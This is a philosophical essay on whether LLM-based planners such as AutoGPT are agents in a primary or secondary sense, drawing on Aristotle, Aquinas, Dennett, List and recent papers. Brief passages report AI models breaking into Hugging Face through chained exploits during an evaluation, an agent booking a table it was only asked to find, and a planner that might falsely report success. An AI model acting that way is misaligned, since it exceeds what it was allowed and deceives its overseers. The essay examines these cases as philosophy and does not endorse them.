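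### Whether the argument needs a decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram in which each fork presents a set of options and each option leads to another fork. It describes a conventional booking script well.

A language model works differently. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Boyd himself describes tokens, at about four characters each, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2025). We could draw all the possible outputs as a tree, but its forks would offer fragments of words, and there would be far too many of them for anyone to have planned. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a command only ten tokens long has this many possible versions:

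100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

This process does not require any comparison of Da Marco with Trattoria Lucia, although the model may write one out along the way.

*Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about self-driving cars, says there is "no if-then" in programming generative AI, because its makers train it on examples. That is roughly right about the model but wrong about the whole planner, because the scaffold is full of if-then rules, such as running a command if the model's text contains one. But those rules don't determine which restaurant to book. According to the forum post *On AutoGPT*, the program used GPT-4 to generate tasks, prioritize them and add new ones to the queue during a run. Many of the alternatives therefore didn't exist until the program was running.

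Boyd's argument is stronger without the tree, because if a programmer had drawn every branch in advance, there would be little reason to say that the program acts on its own. Boyd needs to claim only that a planner's steps tend to serve its goal and that nobody settled all of them beforehand.

The tree made it clear what "in pursuit of an end goal" means, because it marked the goal at the end of a branch. Without the diagram, someone has to show that the planner's output is directed at the goal and doesn't merely resemble what people write when they are pursuing one. One way to check is to ask whether the planner would have tried a third restaurant if Trattoria Lucia had been full, or stopped looking up menus if Anna had set no price limit. If it kept adjusting in such ways, rather than producing the same plan regardless, Boyd would have the evidence he needs.

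### What Boyd wrote about tool calls in 2026

Boyd returned to the subject in *Offloading Ourselves* (2026). The essay is the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Boyd wrote it on behalf of the whole council, with contributions from two other members, so it isn't purely a statement of his own views.

Near the beginning he writes that newer coding agents "possess a kind of agency" because they can make tool calls and control computer and robotics systems. A tool call is a command like the one that booked Anna's table. His remark fits a definition of agency in the 2025 essay on situational awareness, "the ability to directly affect the real world".

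Tool calls can't be the whole explanation, though. If someone had disconnected the form-filling tool just before the planner made Anna's booking, the model could still have written the same command for the 7.45 table, but nothing would have happened at the restaurant. The tool extends what the planner can affect but has no part in selecting the table, and that selection is what Boyd called agency in 2023.

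Boyd sets a much higher standard in a later section of the 2026 document, on human agency. He writes that agency "requires more than directly causing an action". He points out that clicking "order now!" on a meal that a delivery app recommends is not much of an accomplishment, and that AI agents can now do it for us. For Boyd, agency also requires practical reason, which includes discerning the end we are working toward and understanding, at least implicitly, why it is good. He cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard for the view that a unified agent needs autonomy as well as efficacy.

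Boyd doesn't apply this standard to the coding agents he mentioned earlier. If we do, we find that tool calls give them efficacy but not discernment of ends. This would explain why he credits them with only "a kind of" agency. The standard also fills a gap in the 2023 argument, which refers to a greater, primary agency without describing what makes it greater.

The higher standard could exclude people too. Someone who orders whatever the app recommends every evening may not have thought about her ends for weeks. The sensible reply is that she is still able to think about them. Boyd would have to argue that a planner is not. The primary sense of agency should therefore require only the ability to think about one's ends.

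### A stronger version of the argument

With these changes, the argument becomes:

1. In the primary sense, an agent can find suitable means to a goal and can also judge which goals are worth pursuing. Adult humans normally have both capacities.
2. A planner's steps adjust to circumstances in ways that serve a goal, including ways that nobody specified in advance.
3. The planner's final goal comes from people, and their purposes determine whether it has succeeded.
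4. When we call a planner an agent, we therefore rely both on a partial likeness to human agents and on a relation to them.
5. So "agent" is true of a planner in a secondary sense.

This version doesn't need the scale or the decision tree, or assume that planners are clumsy or confined to a screen. The second premise excludes phones and scalpels because they don't adjust their behaviour to serve a goal. It doesn't use the word "chooses" because that word may apply to a planner only by analogy, in which case the premise would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

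Hattiangadi, who denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, might accept the argument's premises about how planners behave and still hold that the likeness is superficial, so that "agent" is a metaphor, like "smiling" said of a meadow. Boyd's best answer is that planners literally make such adjustments. A planner that tries another restaurant after finding the first one full has changed its course in a way that serves the goal. Someone who thinks such adjustment is all there is to agency would instead object to the first premise and call planners and people agents in the same sense.

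Animals also cast doubt on the first premise. A cat stalking a bird hasn't judged that the bird is worth pursuing, but no one else gave the cat this goal. When Boyd wrote of the agency "of mice and men", he grouped animals with people. If he meant that seriously, having goals of one's own may be enough for the kind of agency that planners lack, and evaluating those goals would be a further ability that humans have.

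The third premise is about planners as people now build and use them. If a planner came to pursue a final goal that nobody had given it, the premise would be false of that planner, and the argument would provide no reason to call its agency secondary.

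## Tools, employees and companies as test cases for secondary agency

Boyd's case for calling planners secondary agents depends largely on their final goals coming from other people. Many of the goals people pursue at work also come from others. Suppose Anna had asked Ben, a clerk in her office, to book the dinner. Ben doesn't care for Italian food and wouldn't be at the dinner, and he would have worked within the same limits of price, time and place. Nobody would call him an agent in only a secondary sense. If taking a goal from someone else made an agent secondary, most employees would be secondary agents at work.

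### What a clerk does that a planner may not

One reply is that Ben adopts the goal. He has his own reasons for doing what Anna asks, such as keeping his job or helping a colleague, and he could refuse. The legal idea of an agent includes something similar. *Duties and Stakeholder Theory*, a textbook chapter from Boise State University, describes the agent's authority as both "given and assumed". On this account, Ben has to accept the authority that Anna offers him.

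*Angels and artifacts* (2005), an article about computers as moral agents, describes an older version of the problem. Some people suspected that angels were not independent enough of God to make genuine moral choices, but Aquinas held that angels have free will and that some used it to rebel.

Planners sometimes turn down requests too, because developers train language models to decline certain tasks. Suppose Anna, worried about finding a table, tells her planner to reserve one at six restaurants under false names, and it replies that it won't, because five of the restaurants would lose money. The planner seems to have judged the goal and rejected it.

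Something can fail to carry out an order without refusing it, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the alcohol lock, a device that prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The car won't start for a drunk driver, but it hasn't refused him, because other people decided in advance that he shouldn't drive. The planner's message may be a more flexible version of the lock. The planner's developers did not foresee Anna's request, but they trained the model to decline requests like it. On this reading, the planner puts one principal, the developer, ahead of another, the user, much as Ben would if he told Anna that office policy forbids false names.

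Ben might also refuse because he thinks the scheme is unfair to the restaurants. He presumably learned to think so from his parents, so Sebo's warning about upbringing applies here too. The planner's training doesn't by itself show that the planner's refusal isn't its own. Unlike the planner, though, Ben can ask whether a rule he has been given, such as the office policy, is a good one, and break it if he decides it isn't, even if doing so harms him.

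Researchers could test a planner for something comparable by checking whether it declines requests that are wrong for the same reason but look nothing like its training examples, and whether it changes its answer when Anna has a good justification (the restaurants have asked her to test their booking systems) but not when she merely insists. If the planner passed both tests, "refuses" would be more than a figure of speech. The tests would still leave open whether the planner can reconsider serving Anna at all, as Ben does when he thinks about resigning.

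### Tools that work by themselves

A slave, unlike an employee, cannot resign, and Aristotle calls the slave a living tool (*Politics* I.4). A ship's pilot, he says, has a lifeless tool in the rudder and a living one in the lookout. He then imagines tools that do their own work, either on command or by anticipating what is wanted, like the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which in Homer roll into the gods' assembly by themselves. If shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played lyres in this way, he writes, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

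A planner comes close to the tool Aristotle describes. It works on command, and when AutoGPT booked a table that O'Dell had only asked it to find, it arguably anticipated what he wanted. Aristotle evidently saw no contradiction in a tool that works by itself. On his account, something is a tool because it serves somebody else's activity.

But Aristotle also applied the word to people, which shows the criterion's weakness. He defended slavery partly by claiming that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the capacity to deliberate. That was false of the people he was describing, who made their own plans, including plans to escape. Their masters set their goals at work, and they could be killed for refusing, yet they were agents in the full sense. So neither an assigned goal nor the lack of any safe way to refuse it makes an agent secondary. If planners are secondary agents, it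 must be because they, unlike enslaved people, lack the capacity to deliberate or something close to it.

Aquinas gives a more exact account of what a tool contributes when he asks whether sacraments cause grace (*Summa Theologiae* III, q. 62, a. 1). He distinguishes two kinds of cause. A principal cause acts by its own nature and produces an effect that resembles it, as fire heats things by being hot. An instrumental cause acts only insofar as a principal cause moves it, and the effect resembles the principal cause. For example, a bed resembles the design in the carpenter's mind, not the axe used to make it.

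The axe still has an action of its own, cutting, which it does because it is sharp, whoever swings it. It also makes a bed, but only as the carpenter's instrument. Aquinas adds that the axe does not do these two things separately, since it helps to make the bed by cutting.

In these terms, a planner's own action would be to turn a prompt into text and run the commands in it. It books a dinner only because Anna's request directs that process toward her goal. "The planner booked a table" would then be true in the same way as "the axe made a bed". An instrument can really do something and still depend on a principal for the larger thing it does, so Boyd can hold premises that would otherwise be in tension.

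The comparison with a tool is imperfect. The axe contributes nothing to the design of the bed, but Anna never had Trattoria Lucia or 7.45 in mind, and those details of the booking most closely resemble the plan in the model's own text. The planner therefore looks like an instrument with respect to the goal but more like a principal cause with respect to the means.

Elsewhere in the same part of the *Summa*, Aquinas distinguishes instruments by how they are moved. A craftsman moves an axe by pushing it, a rider moves a horse through its appetites, and a master moves a servant through the servant's own will. Aquinas also explains why a priest who administers a sacrament has to intend to do so. A lifeless instrument needs no intention, because the principal's movement takes its place, but a living minister has to put himself at the principal's service, as Ben does when he agrees to make the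 booking. The planner receives its orders in words, as a servant does, but Boyd and his critics disagree about whether anything in it plays the role of the servant's intention.

### Acting for somebody else

Computer ethicists compared programs with human representatives well before language models could plan. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) wanted to discuss the moral agency of computers without first settling whether they could be intelligent or conscious. They compared computers to stockbrokers, lawyers and performers' managers, whom they call surrogate agents. A surrogate agent pursues a client's interests within the limits of a role. Similarly, a user starts a program to get some outcome, gives it information and expects it to stay within limits.

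Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, illustrates the idea with stockbroking. Investors used to telephone a broker, who found a buyer or seller. Now they enter an order on a trading platform, and the software completes it within certain parameters, without anybody specifying each action. The purpose of the trade has not changed. But Johnson and her later co-author Merel Noorman treat the comparison only as an analogy. They deny that a traffic light and a traffic officer are morally the same, even though both can do the same job at a junction.

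According to Johnson and Powers, a human surrogate still has a personal interest in fulfilling the role. A program may lack that interest. They also point out that a human surrogate is often responsible for gathering and updating information, while the information a computer has depends on the program and the user. This second difference has become smaller; Anna's planner, for example, looked up the menu prices and free tables without her help. It is much less clear that planners have acquired any stake in doing the job well, and a planner could become an excellent surrogate without one.

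Being a surrogate is also compatible with full agency, since a broker is a surrogate only while she is working for a client. We can therefore use the surrogate model to decide what to expect of a planner that acts for Anna, but we can't use it to determine whether the planner is a primary or a secondary agent.

Another reason Johnson ranks programs lower is that, as Tollon reports, she thinks the intentions of designers and users together wholly determine what a computer system is directed at. That is plausible for a trading order with fixed parameters, but neither Anna nor any developer specifically intended the 7.45 table. They had a general intention that the program find something suitable, but Anna would have the same intention if she told Ben to find somewhere nice, and it wouldn't determine his choice.

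The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek takes a less strict view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an artefact's agency is bound up with that of its designers and users but can't be reduced to theirs. This view describes the planner better, but it also applies to any artefact that shapes what people do, so it gives no special reason to call planners agents.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that "agentic AI" is human agency that people delegate to a computer system. People set the objectives, constraints, evaluation criteria and stopping conditions, and the system selects and carries out operations within them. He applies this view even to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models chained together unforeseen exploits and broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Fenoglio calls the break-in "unsupervised execution, not autonomy",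 because the models were pursuing an objective that people had given them and set no norm for themselves.

Delegation alone doesn't distinguish language models from people, since Anna also delegates when she asks Ben. If Ben hacked into Trattoria Lucia's booking system to free a table, he would be pursuing her goal by a route she hadn't specified, but few people would attribute the break-in to Anna's agency. Fenoglio therefore needs another reason to treat the models differently, and he appeals to accountability. Ben belongs to a practice in which other people can challenge him, ask for his reasons and penalize him. Fenoglio holds that a language model does not, however capable it becomes.

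Fenoglio says explicitly that no behaviour could satisfy this criterion, because it concerns a position in a social practice. The July incident therefore couldn't be evidence for or against his view. He also leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the position it now lacks. If they could, what he describes as delegated agency would depend partly on how people choose to treat the system.

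### Whether observers supply the agency

Holtgrave (2025), in *An Agent or a Tool?*, thinks people call AI an agent mostly because they don't know how to use it. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. At first the results are often far from what she wants, especially when the goal is complex. She gradually learns how to word her commands and what to expect, and masters the robot as she has mastered other devices. Bystanders who lack this knowledge insist the robot made the picture. She says she made it, using a robot, and Holtgrave thinks anyone who knew what she knows would have to agree.

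He doesn't deny that we could define a weak notion of agency that fits the robot, but he asks why we should want to if a human agent is already involved and we can describe the event equally well by mentioning only her. The painter doesn't need to understand how the robot works, just as a photographer doesn't need to understand the physics of a camera. She doesn't need to control every detail either. Someone who throws dice can intend a chance result, and nobody thinks the dice are a second agent.

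Dice are a poor model for Anna's planner. The lack of a suitable table at Da Marco wouldn't affect how dice fall, but it changed the planner's output in a way that kept her goal within reach. An explanation of the booking has to include how that change served her goal. An engineer could include this without using the word "agent", so it doesn't refute Holtgrave's position, but the appearance of agency comes from more than unpredictability.

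Knowing how to use people also doesn't abolish their agency. An experienced manager knows how to brief Ben and when he is likely to improvise, but Ben is still an agent. Holtgrave considers a labourer on a building site who seems to be both an agent and a tool. He replies that if the construction fails, it would be implausible to blame the managers for not knowing how to use the labourer. Sometimes that is the right explanation, as when a foreman gives a trainee hopeless instructions. When it is wrong, that is because the labourer understood the job and could have done it properly. Holtgrave would have to show that nothing similar is true of a planner, but the story of the painter assumes this.

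Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption behind most of this debate that agency is a property of an individual. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people ascribe agency to one another in social relations, and that doing so can't be separated from holding one another accountable. Agency may therefore vary with the observer and the setting, so they consider it nonsense to say that AI models have "increasing agency". They compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and found an element of accountability only in Cristiano Castelfranchi's, which included the expectation that an agent will return a favour.

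They suggest some questions for people who use AI agents. Would you blame the agent for a failure, or praise it for a success? Do you consider it answerable for what it did? Would you give it a present and expect one back? If Ben bungled the booking, Anna could expect an explanation and more care next time. She could ask the planner for an explanation too, but Timaite and Castelle doubt that what a model writes afterwards has much to do with how it produced the earlier output. To the extent that such questions sound absurd, they think, the programs are agents in name only. They allow that law or convention could change this, and note that California has already granted and revoked a limited agency of this kind for driverless cars.

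This account allows a different distinction between primary and secondary agents. Timaite and Castelle quote the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues as saying that "not all entities can grant agency". Primary agents could be those who can grant it, and secondary agents those who can only receive it. A planner would then be called an agent because others attribute agency to it, and Ben would be a primary agent even while running Anna's errand.

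But a society can be wrong about who is an agent. If agency were only what others ascribe, people who treated slaves as living tools would have made them less than full agents, when in fact they failed to recognize that the slaves were agents. Timaite and Castelle could answer that enslaved people held one another accountable, whatever their masters thought. That is true, but enslaved people could do so because they were able to understand a complaint and respond to it, an ability their masters had not given them. Accountability therefore requires abilities in the person held accountable as well as a relationship between at least two parties.

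### Companies and the purposes people give them

People create companies and give them their purposes, yet some philosophers count companies as agents in their own right. List (2021) defends this view in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, building on a theory he developed with Philip Pettit. He argues that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is more than shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend, because social scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, he argues, we have provisional grounds for believing it has that property, just as we have for believing in gravity. Workers on strike don't form a group agent in this sense, because the agency remains with the individuals.

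List and Pettit have studied a voting puzzle that shows why the members' own views may not be enough. Suppose the company that owns Trattoria Lucia has three directors. Its rule is to open a second restaurant if a majority thinks there is demand and a majority thinks the company can afford it.

| | Is there demand? | Can the company afford it? | Should it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
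| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the rule, the company opens the restaurant even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. A supplier trying to predict whether the company will soon buy ovens should ask what the company has decided, not what most of its directors would prefer.

Someone who knew the rule and every vote could make the same prediction without calling the company an agent. "Indispensable" must therefore mean indispensable to people who lack such details or want an explanation that holds for many firms. Holtgrave would count that as ignorance. List would presumably say that good science often leaves out detail. For companies, List's answer seems better, because a general theory of how firms compete couldn't include every director's vote.

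List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states that set goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in light of its representations. He applies this definition to people, animals, companies and AI systems, and suggests that group agency may even be a special case of artificial intelligence. He adds that some weaker AI systems may be best regarded as advanced tools. The definition does not restrict where the goals come from, so a planner with a stored request, a record of its search results and a form-filling tool looks like a candidate, although Hattiangadi would deny that anything in it amounts to a belief or a desire.

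If List is right, a thing can be an intentional agent while pursuing goals that somebody else gave it. But it may still not be an agent in the primary sense, which includes the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, because List's conditions don't require that ability. He treats normative reasoning as a further capacity that adult humans have, and moral agency as more demanding than intentional agency.

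Companies seem able to reconsider their goals. Nokia started in 1865 as a wood-pulp mill and later became the world's largest maker of mobile phones, which its founder can't have had in mind. But the managers and directors who changed its business were already agents in the primary sense. The company really can revise its purpose, but only through them. This resembles participation more than an independent ability, so a company is a doubtful example of a primary agent. Ben is a better example because he shows that a primary agent can work toward someone else's goal, which is enough to defeat the claim that derived goals make an agent secondary.

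Boyd can keep his conclusion if he changes the premise about goals. Whether an agent can reconsider a goal matters more than where the goal came from. Ben can reconsider his own goals, and a company can reconsider its goals through its directors, even after its founders are dead. A planner like Anna's may drop one restaurant for another, but as people now build such programs, Anna or someone else outside the program has to change the final goal.

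## Whether a planner acts intentionally

When Anna's planner dropped Da Marco for Trattoria Lucia, it may have done so for a reason, or it may only have produced the sort of text that people with such a reason write. Philosophers who deny that planners are agents usually take the latter view. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. An agent in the full sense acts intentionally.
2. An intentional action is one that the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions explain.
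3. Planners have no beliefs, desires or intentions.
4. Therefore, planners are not agents in the full sense.

The argument is valid, and Hattiangadi's position in Montreal amounts to a defence of premise 3. Boyd could accept the conclusion, since he thinks planners are agents only in a secondary sense. But he can't ignore premise 3, because if a planner has nothing that even resembles a belief or an aim, it resembles human agents only in the text it produces. Many philosophers also make intention a condition of blame.

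### Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman on intentional action

Most philosophers of action accept that agents act on the basis of reasons and that these reasons explain what they do. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) calls this the "core tenet" of the field. G. E. M. Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman each developed the idea differently, with different implications for planners.

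In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe picked out intentional actions by the question "Why?" Suppose Anna books the table herself. If asked why at each step, she would say that she is typing to fill in a form, filling in the form to reserve a table, and reserving the table to give three guests dinner. Each answer places what she is doing within a larger purpose. If her sleeve had brushed the screen and confirmed a booking, she would have answered "Why did you book a table?" with "I didn't know I had", and the booking would not have been intentional.

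Anscombe called the knowledge Anna has in the first case practical knowledge. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) summarizes it in three criteria: a person acts intentionally only if she knows what she is doing, knows it without observing herself, and can explain why she is doing it without observing herself.

A planner can also answer "Why?", perhaps by replying that 7.45 was the free time closest to 7.30. But the model keeps no record between calls, so this answer comes from a new call with a log of the run in its prompt. That looks more like Anna working out from an old email why she must have picked Trattoria Lucia. The log is arguably the planner's memory, and remembering isn't observing. Either way, Anscombe was interested in what agents know while they act, and the note the model writes just before a command is better evidence of that than a later explanation.

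Zhang and Varshney think no such text could be enough. People learn to give reasons among others who can question them, and they think an AI system's explanations only simulate this. They base the claim largely on AI's lack of consciousness, which they take for granted. They are more persuasive when they argue that relying on an AI system can leave users with less practical knowledge of what they are doing. If a guest asks Anna why they are eating at Trattoria Lucia and she can only say that the program booked it, she has less practical knowledge of her own dinner than if she had chosen the place.

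Davidson wanted to know what makes one of a person's several reasons the one she acted on. Anna may believe that Trattoria Lucia is near the station and also that its owner, an old friend, would be glad of the business. Either belief, with a matching desire, would make her choice reasonable, but perhaps only one led her to choose it. Davidson concluded that the reason for an action is a belief and a desire that together cause it. He recognized that this isn't sufficient for acting intentionally. If Anna's wish for the table makes her so nervous that her hand jerks and hits "confirm", her wish causes the booking, but she doesn't book intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases. For the planner to meet Davidson's condition, the note about 7.45 must have helped to produce the booking command, not merely come before it.

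Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a belief and a desire. Anna can want to eat at two restaurants on Friday night. Once she intends to eat at one of them, she stops comparing them, works out how to get there, and turns down a meeting that would conflict with dinner. Her plan can leave details for later, but it limits what else she can consistently decide.

Planners satisfy this account better than they satisfy the others. At step 2 of its run, Anna's planner produced an outline that the later steps filled in. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that agents for writing software often list their steps explicitly and then follow them. For Bratman, though, writing a list isn't enough. If the list included checking prices, but the planner booked without checking them and no later step showed any sign of the omission, we would have little reason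 to call the list an intention.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests a way to identify beliefs and desires that does not depend on words. It uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much we learn about one quantity by finding out another. Let *O* be a system's past observations and *A* its actions. A belief *B* is then a part of the system's state that shares a lot of information with its observations, while a desire *D* is independent of them but shares a lot of information with its actions:

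I(B; O) is high, I(D; O) = 0, I(D; A) is high

In Anna's planner, the list of free tables depends on what the web pages show, so it counts as a belief. Her price limit doesn't depend on the pages but affects which restaurant the planner books, so it counts as a desire. However, a thermostat's temperature reading would also count as a belief, and its setting as a desire. The definition helps find states that might be beliefs or desires, but someone who accepts premise 3 will reasonably ask for more.

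### Habits and animals

While Anna waits for a page to load, she taps her foot. The tapping is something she does, unlike a hiccup, but she may not know she is doing it and has no reason for it. So not every action is intentional. This doesn't refute premise 1, which requires an agent to act intentionally only some of the time. Many habitual actions are still intentional. Anna enters her telephone number without thinking, but she could immediately say why if asked.

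Animals are a harder case for the premise, because a cat can't answer "Why?" but plainly does something when it stalks a bird. According to Wong, philosophers used to hold that action requires reasons and reasons require language, but this view has recently come under heavy criticism. Tyler Burge attributes "primitive agency" even to some single-celled organisms, because the whole organism coordinates what it does. Wong suggests that this could allow for artificial agents, since primitive actions don't necessarily require a mind.

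A planner might meet a version of Burge's condition, since the model coordinates the scaffold's tools. But it isn't an organism, and some philosophers ground agency in an organism's work of keeping itself alive. Even if a planner does have primitive agency, the kind an amoeba has, premise 1 concerns agents in the full sense, such as Anna. The animal cases do show that a system that never acts intentionally could still be an agent of a simpler kind, so the argument can't exclude planners from agency altogether.

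### Dennett's intentional stance

Premise 2 requires that beliefs and desires explain what an agent does. Daniel Dennett accepts something like this but thinks it requires much less than his opponents suppose. He distinguishes three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, we predict it by applying physical laws to its parts. From the design stance, we rely on what the system is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, gives Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is usually easier to predict by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by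 tracing its code.

The same is true of Anna's planner. From the design stance, we can predict that the scaffold will keep running commands until the model ends the task, but not what the planner would have done if Trattoria Lucia had been full. If we treat the planner as wanting a table near 7.30 and believing that Trattoria Lucia had none, we can predict that it would have tried a third restaurant.

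Commentators disagree about what follows from such a success. Freire and colleagues describe the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system really has, and they find no strong evidence that present AI systems have genuine intentionality. On their reading, Dennett's view poses no threat to premise 3. But *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes a much stronger statement from Dennett, that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Wong also reads him this way, and explains why Dennett doesn't regard such beliefs as useful fictions. A scientist who could predict every particle in Anna's planner would still miss a pattern if she did not notice that very different web pages lead to the same sort of outcome, a table that suits Anna. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in showing patterns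 like this one.

If Dennett is right, premise 3 is probably false, and we can tell this without examining the program's internals. This reliance on behaviour is also the main weakness of his view. People attribute purposes very readily. In a 1944 experiment, viewers of a short film of moving triangles and circles described chases and fights. Dennett can exclude the triangles by requiring that the intentional stance work better than the alternatives, but it is harder for him to say which beliefs and desires a system has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, and that we are often unsure of both when we study language models. For example, Anna's planner may have been trying to please her, to finish the task, or to produce text of a kind that earned high ratings in training,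 and each of these goals predicts the booking at 7.45.

Some tests would distinguish these possibilities. If falsely reporting success would end the run sooner, a planner trying only to finish should do so, while one trying to get Anna a table should keep looking. Other differences may never appear in behaviour. The paper allows that there may then be no fact about which belief a system really has, and Dennett could accept that without giving up his view.

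Now suppose Anna learned that no language model was involved and that Ben had been typing the "planner's" replies from the next room. The intentional stance would have worked just as well for predicting every step, but the beliefs and desires would have been Ben's. So what produces the behaviour matters, at least for deciding whose beliefs explain it.

### Beliefs and desires as stored sentences

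Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject premise 3 by examining how the program works. They call such programs "language agents" and name AutoGPT as a possible example. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on GPT-3.5. The program saves each character's observations as English sentences in a file called a memory stream. It uses the model to select the important memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which the character can revise as events occur. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

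They then ask what the leading theories of belief and desire imply for such a system. On one common theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character's conversations fit that description, and they would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. Jerry Fodor's theory requires more internal structure. It holds that a belief or desire is an internal state with a content that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, and that the state must affect what the system does in roughly the way everyday psychology would lead us to expect. The sentences in the memory stream seem to meet these conditions.

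Anna's planner has simpler files, but we can ask the same questions about it. The sentence "Trattoria Lucia has a table at 7.45" is true or false. If the scaffold had saved "9.45" by mistake, the planner would probably have tried another restaurant, as we would expect of a person who believed the only free table was at 9.45.

Not every theory of belief and desire gives this result. According to Eric Schwitzgebel, a full belief includes dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. On another theory, desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be true, which would rule out desires in a system that feels nothing. A third defines mental states by the roles psychologists find in human minds, and a planner may be too unlike a human to have states that play those roles. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini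 accept these exceptions but point out that most theories do not require consciousness.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) explains that stored sentences count as beliefs or desires because of the roles the program gives them. Their wording alone isn't enough to make them so. For example, a programmer could make a scaffold add "not" to every sentence it saves and remove the word before the model reads it. The file would then contain the sentence "Anna does not want an Italian restaurant," but the planner would still look for one.

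The case for desires also seems weaker than the case for beliefs. Smallville's characters have sentences of the form "You desire that P", but Anna's planner has a record of her request, which could equally be a belief about what she wants. The record becomes the planner's own desire only if something makes the planner act on it, and this is mostly the model's trained tendency to follow instructions. Dispositional theories may count this tendency as a desire to do what Anna asks, in which case the planner's desire is not in the file.

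*Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (Bradley 2025) argues against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that both the behaviour and the design of language agents give grounds for doubting that they have beliefs and desires. Goldstein is more cautious in a later paper with Levinstein, which argues that language models represent the world but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. The paper notes that users set the goals of today's agents, that the agents start each session without memories, and that training seems to give them a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of aims.

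The planner's lack of memory between sessions is not a strong objection to denying premise 3. A person with severe amnesia who forgets each day by the next morning still has beliefs during the day, and Anna's planner needs its beliefs only until it has booked a table. The fact that the planner's goal comes from outside it isn't decisive either, as Ben's case showed.

Instability is more serious, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the greatest threat. A small change in wording can greatly change what a language model does. If Anna's planner kept to her price limit when she wrote "no more than $50" but ignored it when she wrote "$50 at most", it would be hard to maintain that it wanted to stay within her budget. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that every session might serve one stable goal, such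 as pleasing the user. Treating sessions as separate agents fits planners fairly well, since we don't expect a program that booked dinner on Monday to want anything on Tuesday. But this helps only if the planner's aims are steady within a session. Researchers can test this, for example by rewording the stored request halfway through a run.

### Whether the planner's states have only derived intentionality

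A defender of premise 3 can admit that the file contains sentences about Anna and still deny that the planner has thoughts about her. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something. A menu has only derived intentionality, because it is about food only because people use its words to refer to food. Anna's thought of dinner is about dinner whether or not anyone interprets it. John Searle argued that computers have only derived intentionality. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols and gives good answers to Chinese questions he doesn't understand. On this view, the sentence "Anna wants a table for four" is about Anna because English speakers use the words that way, and the planner would no more have a desire than would a diary containing the same sentence.

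Unlike a diary, the planner telephones restaurants and fills in forms. Its states can guide this behaviour even if their meaning is borrowed. Searle's supporters will reply that software responds only to the shapes of symbols, not to their meanings. But a neuron responds only to electrical and chemical signals. If that doesn't prevent Anna from having beliefs, we need some other reason to think that the way software works prevents the planner from having them.

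Dennett went further and argued that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed our brains to keep track of food, danger and one another. Some theories of representation give a more precise version of a similar idea, that an internal state represents something if a selection process shaped it to keep track of that thing. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is such a process. Developers reward the model for predicting text, not for being right about restaurants, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that an accurate picture of the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it.

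They also describe an experiment that tests how far a model's representations depend on meanings that people assign. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They then trained a second program, a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

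A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information, a general point that Freire and colleagues make. Tree rings, for example, reveal a tree's age to a botanist without the tree using that information. But Freire and colleagues also report that Li's team altered the model's internal record of the board, and that this affected its moves. Nobody had assigned those internal states a meaning, and the researchers had to discover what they tracked. If derived intentionality is intentionality that someone else gives, a language model's states don't fit the description in at least this respect. A model that plays Othello is very different from a planner, and nobody has shown that GPT-4 kept a comparable internal record of free tables. Still, Searle's objection is much stronger against the English sentences in a planner's files than against the states of the model that reads them.

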